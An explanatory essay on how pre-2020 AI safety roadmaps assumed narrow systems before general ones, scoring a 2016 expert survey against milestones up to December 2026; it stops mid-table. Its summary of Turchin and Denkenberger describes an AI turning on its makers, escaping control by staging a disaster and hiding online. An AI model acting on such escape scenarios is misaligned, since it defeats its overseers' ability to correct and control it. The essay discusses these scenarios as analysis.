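# AI safety plans that expected narrow systems before general ones

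## Narrow AI, general AI and the expected order

Plans for developing artificial intelligence (AI) safely usually include a guess about what will come first. Before 2020, company roadmaps, government policies and research agendas often contained the same guess, that machines would master separate tasks one at a time, each with its own system, and that a machine able to do most of what a person can do would come last. A staged roadmap is a plan that divides the development of AI into successive stages, often with different risks or duties at each. Its assumed order is the sequence of capabilities or events that its authors take for granted, whether or not they write it down.

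From 2019 onwards, developers released single programs that could translate, summarise, answer questions and, later, write computer code, while many individual tasks still had no machine that could do them well. How much this damaged each older plan depends on the order it relied on. People who say the order "flipped" mean several different things, and the everyday words "narrow" and "general" don't distinguish all of them.

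### Three kinds of system

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small set of related tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a standard example because it only plays Go.

A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The general-purpose models that matter most to safety plans are language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions and take actions.

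In the broad sense, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about exactly where to draw the line, and no existing system is one they all accept as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and recounts that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. It lists ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A machine that beat the median adult in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, while one that fell below the median in even one would probably struggle with some real-world work.

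Other definitions set different requirements. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed, among other tests, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a robot. The choice of definition affects any claim about the order in which narrow and general systems will arrive. Under OpenAI's wording, a machine that can do everything on request but never acts on its own is not yet AGI. If AGI must pass the cooking test, it cannot arrive before dexterous robots do.

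### Skill and breadth

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates narrowness from weakness, which are easily confused, using a grid called "Levels of AGI". The rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. The columns show generality, or how many tasks the system covers at that standard. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

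| Performance | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
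| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, in the bottom row of the narrow column because it outperforms the world's top scientists at that task. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 four rows higher, in the general column. A general system's rating depends on the minimum standard it reaches on most tasks, so doing better on a few does not raise it. They estimated that ChatGPT was already "Competent" at short essays and simple code, but still "Emerging" at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks.

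The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, which limits its use for dating the arrival of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, explains that these degrees depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Even the line between narrow and general is hard to draw. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold as narrow, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several kinds of molecular problem. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to test and what share of them a system must pass. Any of these decisions can change which kind of system counts as having come first.

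### How developers train a language model

For most of the 2010s, AI developers collected examples of correct behaviour on one task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on examples it had not seen. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, called the resulting systems "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists". Developers could instead train a single system on many tasks at once, but somebody had to prepare the data for each task. The two most ambitious attempts they knew of had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. Judging by how many examples ordinary systems need, they thought hundreds or thousands of pairs might be required. General systems built this way would take more work and arrive later than narrow ones, which helps explain why people expected narrow systems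 first.

Language models take another route. Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and cleaning out duplicates and harmful material. Then comes pre-training. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The true next word is already there in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The training software scores the prediction with a number called the loss, which for a passage of words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

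loss = − Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

If the model gave the true word a probability of one half, that word adds about 0.7 to the loss; if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the word adds about 4.6. The software then shifts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that, to write text with the finished model, the software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

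Pre-training produces a model that continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the answers that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they also reward answers that a computer verifies as correct. Finally, they add other software around the model, including filters and tools.

Language models pick up translation and arithmetic in pre-training because the text is full of people doing these things, even though nothing in the training singles them out. In their web data, Radford and colleagues found a sentence containing the French words "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", followed by the English meaning in brackets. A model that can translate a little will give the bracketed words a higher probability than one that can't, so training that lowers the loss on such sentences also tends to improve translation.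 In the same way, pages of questions and answers tend to teach facts, and articles with a short version attached tend to teach summarising.

Radford and colleagues also put the point formally. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), while a general one has to estimate p(output | input, task). Since people can describe a task in words, the task can be included as text in the input. The training objective for a supervised language task is the ordinary next-word objective applied only to the words of the answer, so a model with the lowest possible loss on all the text would also have the lowest possible loss on the task. No actual training run reaches that minimum, and in the team's preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly from general text than from explicit supervision.

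GPT-2 had many abilities, though most of them were poor. It could translate, answer factual questions and summarise news articles, and nobody had trained it for any of these tasks. Its makers had filtered non-English pages out of the data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, some 500 times less than earlier research on translation without paired texts had used. The model still scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 30% to 50% for specialised systems. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random.

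### From GPT-2 to the agents of late 2026

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, but the company released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text at scale. GPT-3 followed in 2020. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes how users could get the same unchanged model to do addition or write essays and poetry by giving it a prompt, which contained instructions or a few examples. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought such a model to the general public.

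Developers then trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In July 2025 systems of this kind from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Meanwhile companies were building agents, which are models that work towards a goal the user states in ordinary language, with tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reported that the best agents succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. By December 2026 agents, alone or in large teams, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

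### Errors of date and errors of order

A forecast of such a history makes an error of date if it gets the sequence right but the years wrong, and an error of order if it gets the sequence wrong. A forecaster who puts event A before event B makes an error of order if B comes first, however close the predicted years were.

The accuracy of a forecast's dates does not determine whether it has the order right. An invented forecast might put a kitchen robot in 2040 and a general assistant in 2060. If the robot arrives in 2022 and the assistant in 2025, the dates are wrong by 18 and 35 years, but the order is right. Another might put the robot in 2040 and the assistant in 2042. If the assistant arrives in 2040 and the robot in 2042, the order is wrong even though each date is off by only two years.

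If a safety plan gets only the dates wrong, its stages still happen in the expected order, and people have to do the same work sooner or can do it later. If it gets the order wrong, something that a later stage was going to use may not exist yet. For example, if the plan was to learn from household robots how to supervise general assistants, and the assistants come first, people cannot get those lessons by working faster. Morris and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a system acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, a combination that may be dangerous. A plan with the right order may still fail if every stage comes so early that twenty years of expected preparation shrink to a few months.

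### Three meanings of "the order flipped"

The phrase usually means that a system with modest ability at very many tasks arrived while most of those tasks still had no expert machine of their own. The older expectation was that developers would build expert-level narrow systems for one task after another, and that general systems would come out of that accumulated skill. AlphaGo does not refute the claim, which allows that some narrow experts came early. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) held a version of it in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, writing that larger models had brought large gains in generality while specialist ability advanced extremely slowly.

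Others mean that language and reasoning came before physical skill. This claim compares two kinds of task and doesn't concern how many tasks one system covers. It could be true even if every system were narrow, as long as programs that translate and prove theorems came before robots that cook and clean. Morris and colleagues remarked in 2023 that physical abilities seemed to be lagging, and they did not make them a requirement for AGI.

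The claim that the order flipped can also mean that machines could interpret ordinary requests before they could carry out long projects unsupervised. In the 2000s, as Burden and colleagues recount, safety researchers came to model advanced AI as a rational agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. The machine pursues its goal competently from the start, and the danger is that the stated goal differs from what people meant. The claim needs some care, because autonomy is partly a matter of choice. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from tools that a person fully controls to fully autonomous agents, and stress that greater capability makes autonomy possible but does not determine how much of it people will grant.

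Any of these claims could hold while the other two fail, and a given plan may depend on only one of them. A law that sorts products by their declared use depends on when breadth arrives, but not on when robots can cook. A research programme based on the expectation that machines will pursue goals long before they can understand human wishes depends on the relation between understanding and autonomy. We can therefore ask which order each of the older plans needed, if any, and the same question applies to current plans. In 2026 AI companies and governments tie many of their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter measures. Do those thresholds rest on a new assumed order, and what would fail if that one were also wrong?

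## Finding the order a plan assumes: roadmaps written before 2020

Few authors write "we assume that A will come before B", so readers usually have to infer the assumption from a list of stages, a set of dates or a definition. Four steps are enough to find it in most plans.

1. List the stages in the authors' own terms, with any dates they give.
2. Mark which stage must come before which, and why. The reason may lie in the meaning of the words (a machine cannot escape from its makers before somebody has built it), in a claim that builders need the earlier stage to reach the later one, or just in a forecast. Where the authors don't commit themselves, leave the pair unmarked.
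3. Note whether the authors state the sequence or only imply it, for instance through the examples they choose.
4. Write down which measure belongs to which stage. A measure can be a law, a research programme, a training method or a promise to keep watch.

If one event comes before another by definition, they can't happen in the wrong order, though they may never happen. A claim about how developers must build AI systems, however, is disproved once someone finds another way to build them.

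The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the risks of machines far more capable than people, implies an order in its example of a "moderate takeoff", in which AI passes from below human ability to far above it relatively quickly. In the example, machines in 2020 are good at a few simple games. Over the next thirty years they improve at specific tasks such as translation and self-driving. By 2047 some have vaguely human-like abilities at the level of a young child. In late 2065 they still fall short of a smart adult, and by 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein. The passage is about speed, and the dates are only illustrations, but translation improves as a separate task long before any machine has a child's general abilities. No safeguard in the passage depends on that order, so a mistake in it would do little harm.

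### Turchin and Denkenberger's ages of AI

The order matters more in Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts several dozen ways AI could end civilisation or kill everyone. They took their order from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to grow steadily in power until one system could improve itself, overtake all the others and govern the world. They based their dates mainly on a 2017 survey of AI researchers.

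| Stage | What the AI can do | Date | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, existing | Plays games, drives cars; cannot improve itself | "now" | Accidents in critical infrastructure; help with dangerous biotechnology |
| Narrow AI, expected soon | "Robotic brains" with some natural language, in cars, drones and home robots | from 2024 | Swarms of killer drones; ransomware that pays people to improve it |
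| Young AI | Exceeds most people but is not yet superintelligent; improves itself | 50% chance of human level by 2061 | Killing people to gain power; staging a disaster in order to escape |
| Mature AI | Controls the Earth, and later perhaps the galaxy | 2100 | Pursuing a worthless goal such as making paperclips; breaking down after people have come under its rule |

Turchin and Denkenberger stated this order openly, as a baseline for comparing other scenarios. In the young stage, an AI begins to improve itself, turns against its makers, spends some time "jailed" under their control, then escapes and hides on the internet while it gathers strength. They allowed that an AI might skip some of these steps, but the order within this stage is close to a matter of definition, since an AI has to escape before it can hide after escaping.

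The step from narrow to young AI has weaker support because it rests on a forecast. Turchin and Denkenberger report that about a tenth of the researchers in the survey expected human-level AI as early as 2023, and they left exact timing outside the scope of their paper. But they treated an AI's power as rising with time, and used that link as "an estimate of the time to prepare the defense". A defender who trusts that estimate expects to deal with weak systems for decades before strong ones appear.

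Their main conclusion was that safety theory "must be customized for each AI development level". Narrow AI depends mostly on people, so they thought that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to it. They suggested that antivirus companies could prepare for computer viruses containing narrow AI if such viruses appeared gradually, or that people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. With a young AI, safety measures would need to restrain the system itself. They argued that a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser would behave in almost the same way at this stage, because each would first need to survive and gain strength.

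Customising by level requires breadth, power, self-improvement and independence to rise more or less together, since each stage assumes a particular combination of them. It does not in itself require the levels to arrive in order. A model that can attempt most written tasks, cannot improve itself and acts only when someone types a request has the breadth of one stage and the dependence of another. Turchin and Denkenberger discussed a similar case, human-level AI that does not improve itself. They judged many of its risks to be like those of narrow AI and gave it no separate stage in their timeline.

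Turchin and Denkenberger expected catastrophic risks to begin in the narrow stage, before the young one. They put AI-aided biological and cyber attacks there, some of them among the risks of systems that already existed. They pointed out that a narrow system can be superhuman in one domain, which might be finding weaknesses in software or writing deceptive emails. They expected viruses with some command of language, which could trick people through chatbots or scan someone's mail and compose a convincing message. They cited early neural text generators as evidence that a program could do this without fully understanding language. They also feared that a biohacker could use narrow AI to identify especially dangerous genomes, and they listed bioterrorists' use of narrow AI among the scenarios that other researchers had missed or neglected. They expected the danger to come from a specialised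 tool, but their warning about these attacks did not depend on general systems coming late.

### The "broad chasm" of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the US government's view of AI in the last months of the Obama administration. The Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, divided AI into only two stages, narrow and general. Narrow AI covered specific applications such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI meant AGI in the broad sense, which the Council called "notional", and it saw "a broad chasm" between the two.

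John Holdren and Megan Smith, who headed science and technology policy at the White House, stated the order in their covering letter. They considered it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or before about 2036. Until then, they expected machines to overtake people on "more and more tasks", but did not rank them.

The Council explained the chasm by describing narrow AI as a set of separate problems, which researchers solved with a shared toolkit of methods plus some algorithms made for each problem. Because each application seemed to need its own methods, nobody could extend the solution to one problem into general intelligence, and researchers had made "little headway" in decades of trying. In a footnote, the Council noted that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay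 people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Early predictions about machine translation had also been wildly optimistic. The Council thought it a mistake to conclude from a machine's success at one task that it would soon do many.

The Council expected narrow successes to accumulate first but doubted that they would lead to general systems. Some of the researchers it consulted, though, expected narrow systems to broaden gradually.

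The historical warning was sound, and it applied to every chess program. The argument about methods was weaker, because the Council inferred the difficulty of general AI from finished systems. Those systems were narrow because engineers in 2016 usually trained a separate one for each job. The training method was much less narrow, and the Council itself described machine learning as a general method that people can apply to all sorts of problems if they have the data. The inference would hold only as long as engineers kept using that method one task at a time.

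The Council's dates also fit poorly with some of its evidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the end of the period for which Holdren and Smith called it very unlikely. The Council regarded the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but its own estimate was no more certain.

The two definitions also leave a large gap between them. A system that attempts hundreds of tasks and does most of them badly isn't narrow, but it falls far short of a person across the full range. Morris and colleagues later classified such systems as general in breadth and "Emerging" in performance. An official using the Council's two categories would have had no name for such a system when it appeared.

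Most of the Council's measures belong to the narrow stage. It wanted the agencies that already regulated products such as cars and aircraft to adapt their rules to the AI inside them. The Federal Aviation Administration had just done something similar for commercial drones under 55 pounds. Licensed operators could fly them by day, within sight and no higher than 400 feet, and the agency planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience and data how to do so safely. For general AI, the Council proposed little beyond long-term research and monitoring for milestones, and it advised that worries about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

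### A curriculum for a single machine

Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, described how their company, GoodAI, meant to build a general machine by teaching it somewhat as parents teach a child. They were not interested in collecting narrow systems. A single system would acquire one skill after another, and they divided its development into five stages:

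- Stage 0: nobody has written any code.
- Stage 1: the system has learned nothing, but programmers have given it some general abilities, such as learning gradually and reusing old skills.
- Stage 2: the system learns simple general skills by copying a teacher, including a simple language and a basic grasp of how the world works.
- Stage 3: the system learns complex and specialised skills and explores for itself. It can now communicate fully, so the teacher can instruct and correct it in words.
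- Stage 4: the system performs as well as most people on a very wide range of tasks, and goes on improving itself beyond that level.

Rosa and Feyereisl based the order of skills in their roadmap on Jean Piaget's studies of how children's thinking develops. They treated the skills as a partial order, in which some skills have fixed predecessors and others can come in any sequence. They wrote that developers "cannot simply skip to a skill in the middle of the roadmap", because each skill builds on earlier ones. Their example is a newborn child who has to get to the airport. The child can move in so many ways that it has almost no chance of finding the way by trial and error, but learning to crawl and then to walk improves the odds. They applied this rule even to problems that others considered solved, such as chess, which they still counted as unsolved because chess programs had not built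 their ability on simpler skills.

This roadmap doesn't fit the expectation that narrow systems would come first. It puts general skills before specialised ones. The system does not need to know the capital of the Czech Republic at Stage 2, and it learns specialised skills only at Stage 3. Language also comes well before the end, in a simple form at Stage 2 and in full at Stage 3.

The teaching method is also a safety measure. A machine given one goal and left to search for a solution may find a harmful one. Rosa and Feyereisl expected a machine taught many skills to try those first, as a child who can walk and open doors will do that before trying to fly. They claimed only that this could make harmful strategies less likely, and they planned a separate roadmap for safety and the future of society. The benefit depends heavily on the order, because it requires a teacher who decides what the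 machine learns at each step. If a system picks up thousands of skills at once from a mass of text, its makers have much less of that control.

### Did people expect language to come last?

Rosa and Feyereisl place language early, which conflicts with an older view that a machine would need nearly all of human intelligence to understand language. Programmers called such problems *AI-complete*. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples: seeing as well as a person, and understanding and speaking a natural language as well as a person. According to the 1993 wording, these problems "may appear to be modular", so that somebody could solve each one separately, but all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problems seemed to need.

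The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", from the mathematics of computation. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can efficiently convert every other NP problem into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Mathematicians prove that such conversions exist, whereas the Jargon File entry relies on a history of failed attempts. Those failures are good evidence that language was hard in 1993, but they don't show that a machine with a command of language would thereby have every other ability.

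In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave a more careful version of the view. He reported that fully human-level common sense and language understanding were "now often thought" to be AI-complete. This would mean, he wrote, that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would "in all likelihood" either have already built one that could do everything else, or be "a very short step" from it.

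This is a weaker claim than "language comes last". Bostrom expected adult-level language to arrive with general intelligence, or possibly just before it. He did not say when partial command of language would arrive, so GPT-2, which understood what it read only weakly, is not a counterexample. The claim also departs from the idea that machines would master tasks one by one, because if language is AI-complete, no narrow system will ever master it.

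Bostrom gave reasons to be cautious about any such claim. In the late 1950s several experts believed that a successful chess machine would reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor", and people once supposed that grandmaster chess needed a high degree of general intelligence. A special-purpose algorithm and fast processors turned out to be enough. After setting out the AI-complete view, Bostrom speculated that a surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning, or for some key ability involved in programming. He added that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting how fast their field would advance or what form the advances would take.

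He also quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had observed that AI could do essentially everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do "without thinking". The hard tasks included analysing a scene, recognising objects and controlling a robot in a natural environment. At least some of the older literature therefore described physical skill as lagging behind reasoning, which is evidence against the claim that everybody expected capable robots first.

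A related expectation was that engineers would need a theory of language before they could build machines that used it well. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) describes how theory and technology diverged early and kept diverging. He concludes that the development of impressively capable chatbots has not substantially deepened our understanding of how human minds process language. Bostrom noted an early sign of this in 2014, when he wrote that newer translation systems learned from paired texts in two languages and that their programmers did not need to speak either one. A plan can assume that theory must come first without assuming that language is AI-complete, so the two assumptions need separate entries in a list of the order a plan assumes.

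### Researchers who planned for known methods

Some researchers in 2016 chose not to base their plans on a sequence of stages. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would happen if developers reached AGI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Turchin and Denkenberger describe what he called "prosaic" AI as a combination of existing technologies, mainly neural networks. They expected such a system to have limited ability to improve itself, but thought it could still be dangerous as a weapon or as part of a repressive state.

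Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and higher still if powerful AI came soon. He argued that building such a machine would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it, so researchers would gain little by waiting to see its design. They could start with the learning systems they already had. Even if AGI needed a new idea, it would probably use many of the same techniques, and some of the work would carry over.

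He did not foresee that broad but mediocre language models would arrive before expert systems for most tasks. He thought developers would most likely train prosaic AGI through trial and error with rewards, and his examples were game-playing systems and an automated company that maximises its profit. His plan held up better than his picture of the technology because it depended little on which systems came before AGI. It did require alignment research to come before AGI, and present systems to resemble future ones closely enough for the research to transfer.

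Taylor and colleagues (2016) also worked from the machine learning of their time. They explored eight research areas. Some concerned value specification, the problem of stating human values precisely enough for a machine to tell good outcomes from bad. Others concerned error tolerance, keeping the consequences acceptable when designers make mistakes. Taylor and colleagues required solutions to apply to systems much more capable than any that existed, so they considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on a system not knowing something it could discover, or being unable to think of a particular strategy. This requirement concerns how capable a system becomes, so researchers can apply it whichever abilities arrive first.

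The table sets out what the four steps yield for each plan or view.

| Plan or view | Stages | Order it assumes | Measure tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow, young and mature AI | Stated: specialised tools, then self-improving AI above most people, then control of the world | Safety theory customised for each level |
| National Science and Technology Council | Narrow and general AI | Stated: more and more separate tasks, with general AI at least decades away | Adapted product rules for narrow AI; research and monitoring for general AI |
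| Rosa and Feyereisl | Five, from no code to human-level AI | Stated: simple general skills, then specialised skills and full language, then human-level ability | Guided teaching at each step, to make harmful strategies less likely |
| Language as AI-complete, in Bostrom's version | None | Implied: adult-level language arrives with general intelligence or just before it | None in the passage |
| *Superintelligence FAQ*, moderate takeoff | None named | Implied: gains on separate tasks, then a child's abilities, then an adult's | None in the passage |
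| Christiano's prosaic AGI | None | Stated: alignment research should come before AGI; no order among abilities | Research on existing learning systems |
| Taylor and colleagues | None | Implied: methods should be ready before much more capable systems; no order among abilities | Eight research areas in value specification and error tolerance |

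## Scoring a predicted order against what happened

The National Science and Technology Council did not rank the tasks it expected machines to master, so there is little to score. A survey from the same year is easier to check because respondents gave dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports the answers of 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. All had published at one of two leading conferences in 2015, and they replied in May and June 2016. Together they estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from winning at poker to proving new theorems. Each person saw four milestones picked at random, so only 24 to 52 people gave dates for any one of them.

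AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published the full questions in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without one.

Some respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats gave three points per person on a curve that rises towards 100% over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each person's points, averaged the curves for each milestone, and took the time at which the averaged curve crossed 50%. They called this time the median, though it is not the middle respondent's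 answer.

Pooling the answers differently gives different dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method and dated a machine-written bestseller to 2059, ten years later than Grace and colleagues had. The form of the question can also change the order. Respondents who answered in years put a good school essay at 7 years and simple Python code at 10, while the pooled figures put the code first. A gap of a year or two is therefore weak evidence that the researchers expected one task before another.

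Some of the gaps were much larger than that. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, including folding laundry and assembling LEGO. They expected mathematics research to take 43 years and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, to take 45. Their order was not entirely consistent, though. High-level machine intelligence would require machines that can do every job, but respondents who were asked when machines could do every job put that 122 years away.

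### When each task became feasible

The table compares ten of the milestones with the position in early December 2026. Waits run from June 2016.

| Milestone | Predicted wait (years) | First met | Actual wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | July 2019 | 3.1 |
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | Not yet | over 10.5 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 6 | No demonstration | over 10.5 |
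| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | 2021 | about 5 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not yet | over 10.5 |
| Write a school history essay | 9.6 | March 2023 | 6.8 |
| Win a 5 km city foot race | 11.8 | April 2026 | 9.9 |
| Write a bestseller | 33 | No demonstration | over 10.5 |
| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | December 2025 | 9.5 |
| Do mathematics research | 43.4 | October 2026 | 10.3 |

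Several of these verdicts depend on wording. The poker milestone requires play good enough to win the World Series of Poker. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It played separate hands rather than a tournament, but a well-funded laboratory could probably have adapted it to tournament play within a year. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's forecasts for AI Impacts, also counted the poker milestone as met.

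The StarCraft result is less clear. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players in October 2019, but the survey's milestone was a system that beats the best players at least half the time while watching a video of the screen. AlphaStar instead received game data through a software interface. Levermore marked the milestone as unmet in February 2023, and no later system is known to have met it.

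The survey's Python milestone required readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex was writing short functions from descriptions and examples in 2021, and Levermore counted the milestone as met. The essay milestone required an essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore judged this unmet, but a month later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on an American school history exam that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages, which a model can avoid by writing new text. If the requirement also covers later tools that try to detect AI writing, the date the milestone was met is less certain.

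The Putnam is an undergraduate math contest with twelve problems worth 120 points in total. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student scored 90. In December, a prover from the company Axiom solved eight problems on the new exam within the students' time limit and the other four in the following days.

The research milestone requires a machine that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). It produced proofs routinely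 and autonomously, but people had supplied the problems. The table marks the milestone as met because a model that makes partial progress has to decide which partial result to state and prove, though a stricter reader would leave the milestone open.

Until recently, robots seemed far from winning the foot race. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 only six of the 21 robots in a Beijing half-marathon finished. All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, a robot steering itself finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo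 had set in March. The robot averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km, a distance that takes the fastest humans more than twelve and a half minutes. Nobody staged the exact race in the survey, but a robot that holds this pace for 21 km can evidently hold it for five.

Robots have made less progress with their hands. The laundry milestone asks for folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a purpose-built French robot that worked an 18-hour shift with a 99.5% success rate, but it folded only white towels, at 68% of a human worker's rate. *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports robots that came closer to human speed. They worked about as fast as a person doing the job casually, though the person had to grip things the way a robot does. One task was folding a shirt, and when that robot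 ran at up to three times its normal speed, the failures clustered at the sleeves. Both tests were easier than folding a shop's mixed pile of clothes.

The LEGO task is further from being achieved. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Product*, had a two-armed robot build real brick structures, but their software had designed the structures to be buildable. *JARVIS* (2026) matches the survey's wording more closely, because it gives AI models a picture manual and control of a simulated robot arm. Nine models averaged 14.71 points out of 100, even with ready-made skills for gripping and placing bricks. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, scored 22 on tasks of one to four bricks and 10 on tasks that averaged about ten bricks, while many shop-bought sets have hundreds.

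The bestseller is the hardest to judge, because a place on the *New York Times* list depends on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing. No openly machine-written novel is known to have reached the list, though a laboratory might be able to produce one that would.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. It takes every possible pair of milestones and asks whether the one that forecasters expected first really came first. If so, the pair is concordant, and if the other came first it is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

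τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and guessing averages 0.

Ten milestones make 45 pairs. Four of the ten have no date yet, but they can still be ordered against those already met, because a task that machines can't do in December 2026 will come after every task they can already do. Only the six pairs of two unmet milestones can't be ordered, which leaves 39 pairs to score.

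The six milestones that machines have met make 15 of those pairs. The researchers expected poker, Python, the essay, the race, the Putnam and then mathematics research. The Putnam came before the race, by four months, and everything else was in the expected order. That gives 14 concordant pairs and one discordant pair. The other 24 pairs set an unmet milestone against one that machines have met:

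| Unmet milestone | Met milestones expected before it (concordant) | Met milestones expected after it (discordant) |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 1 | 5 |
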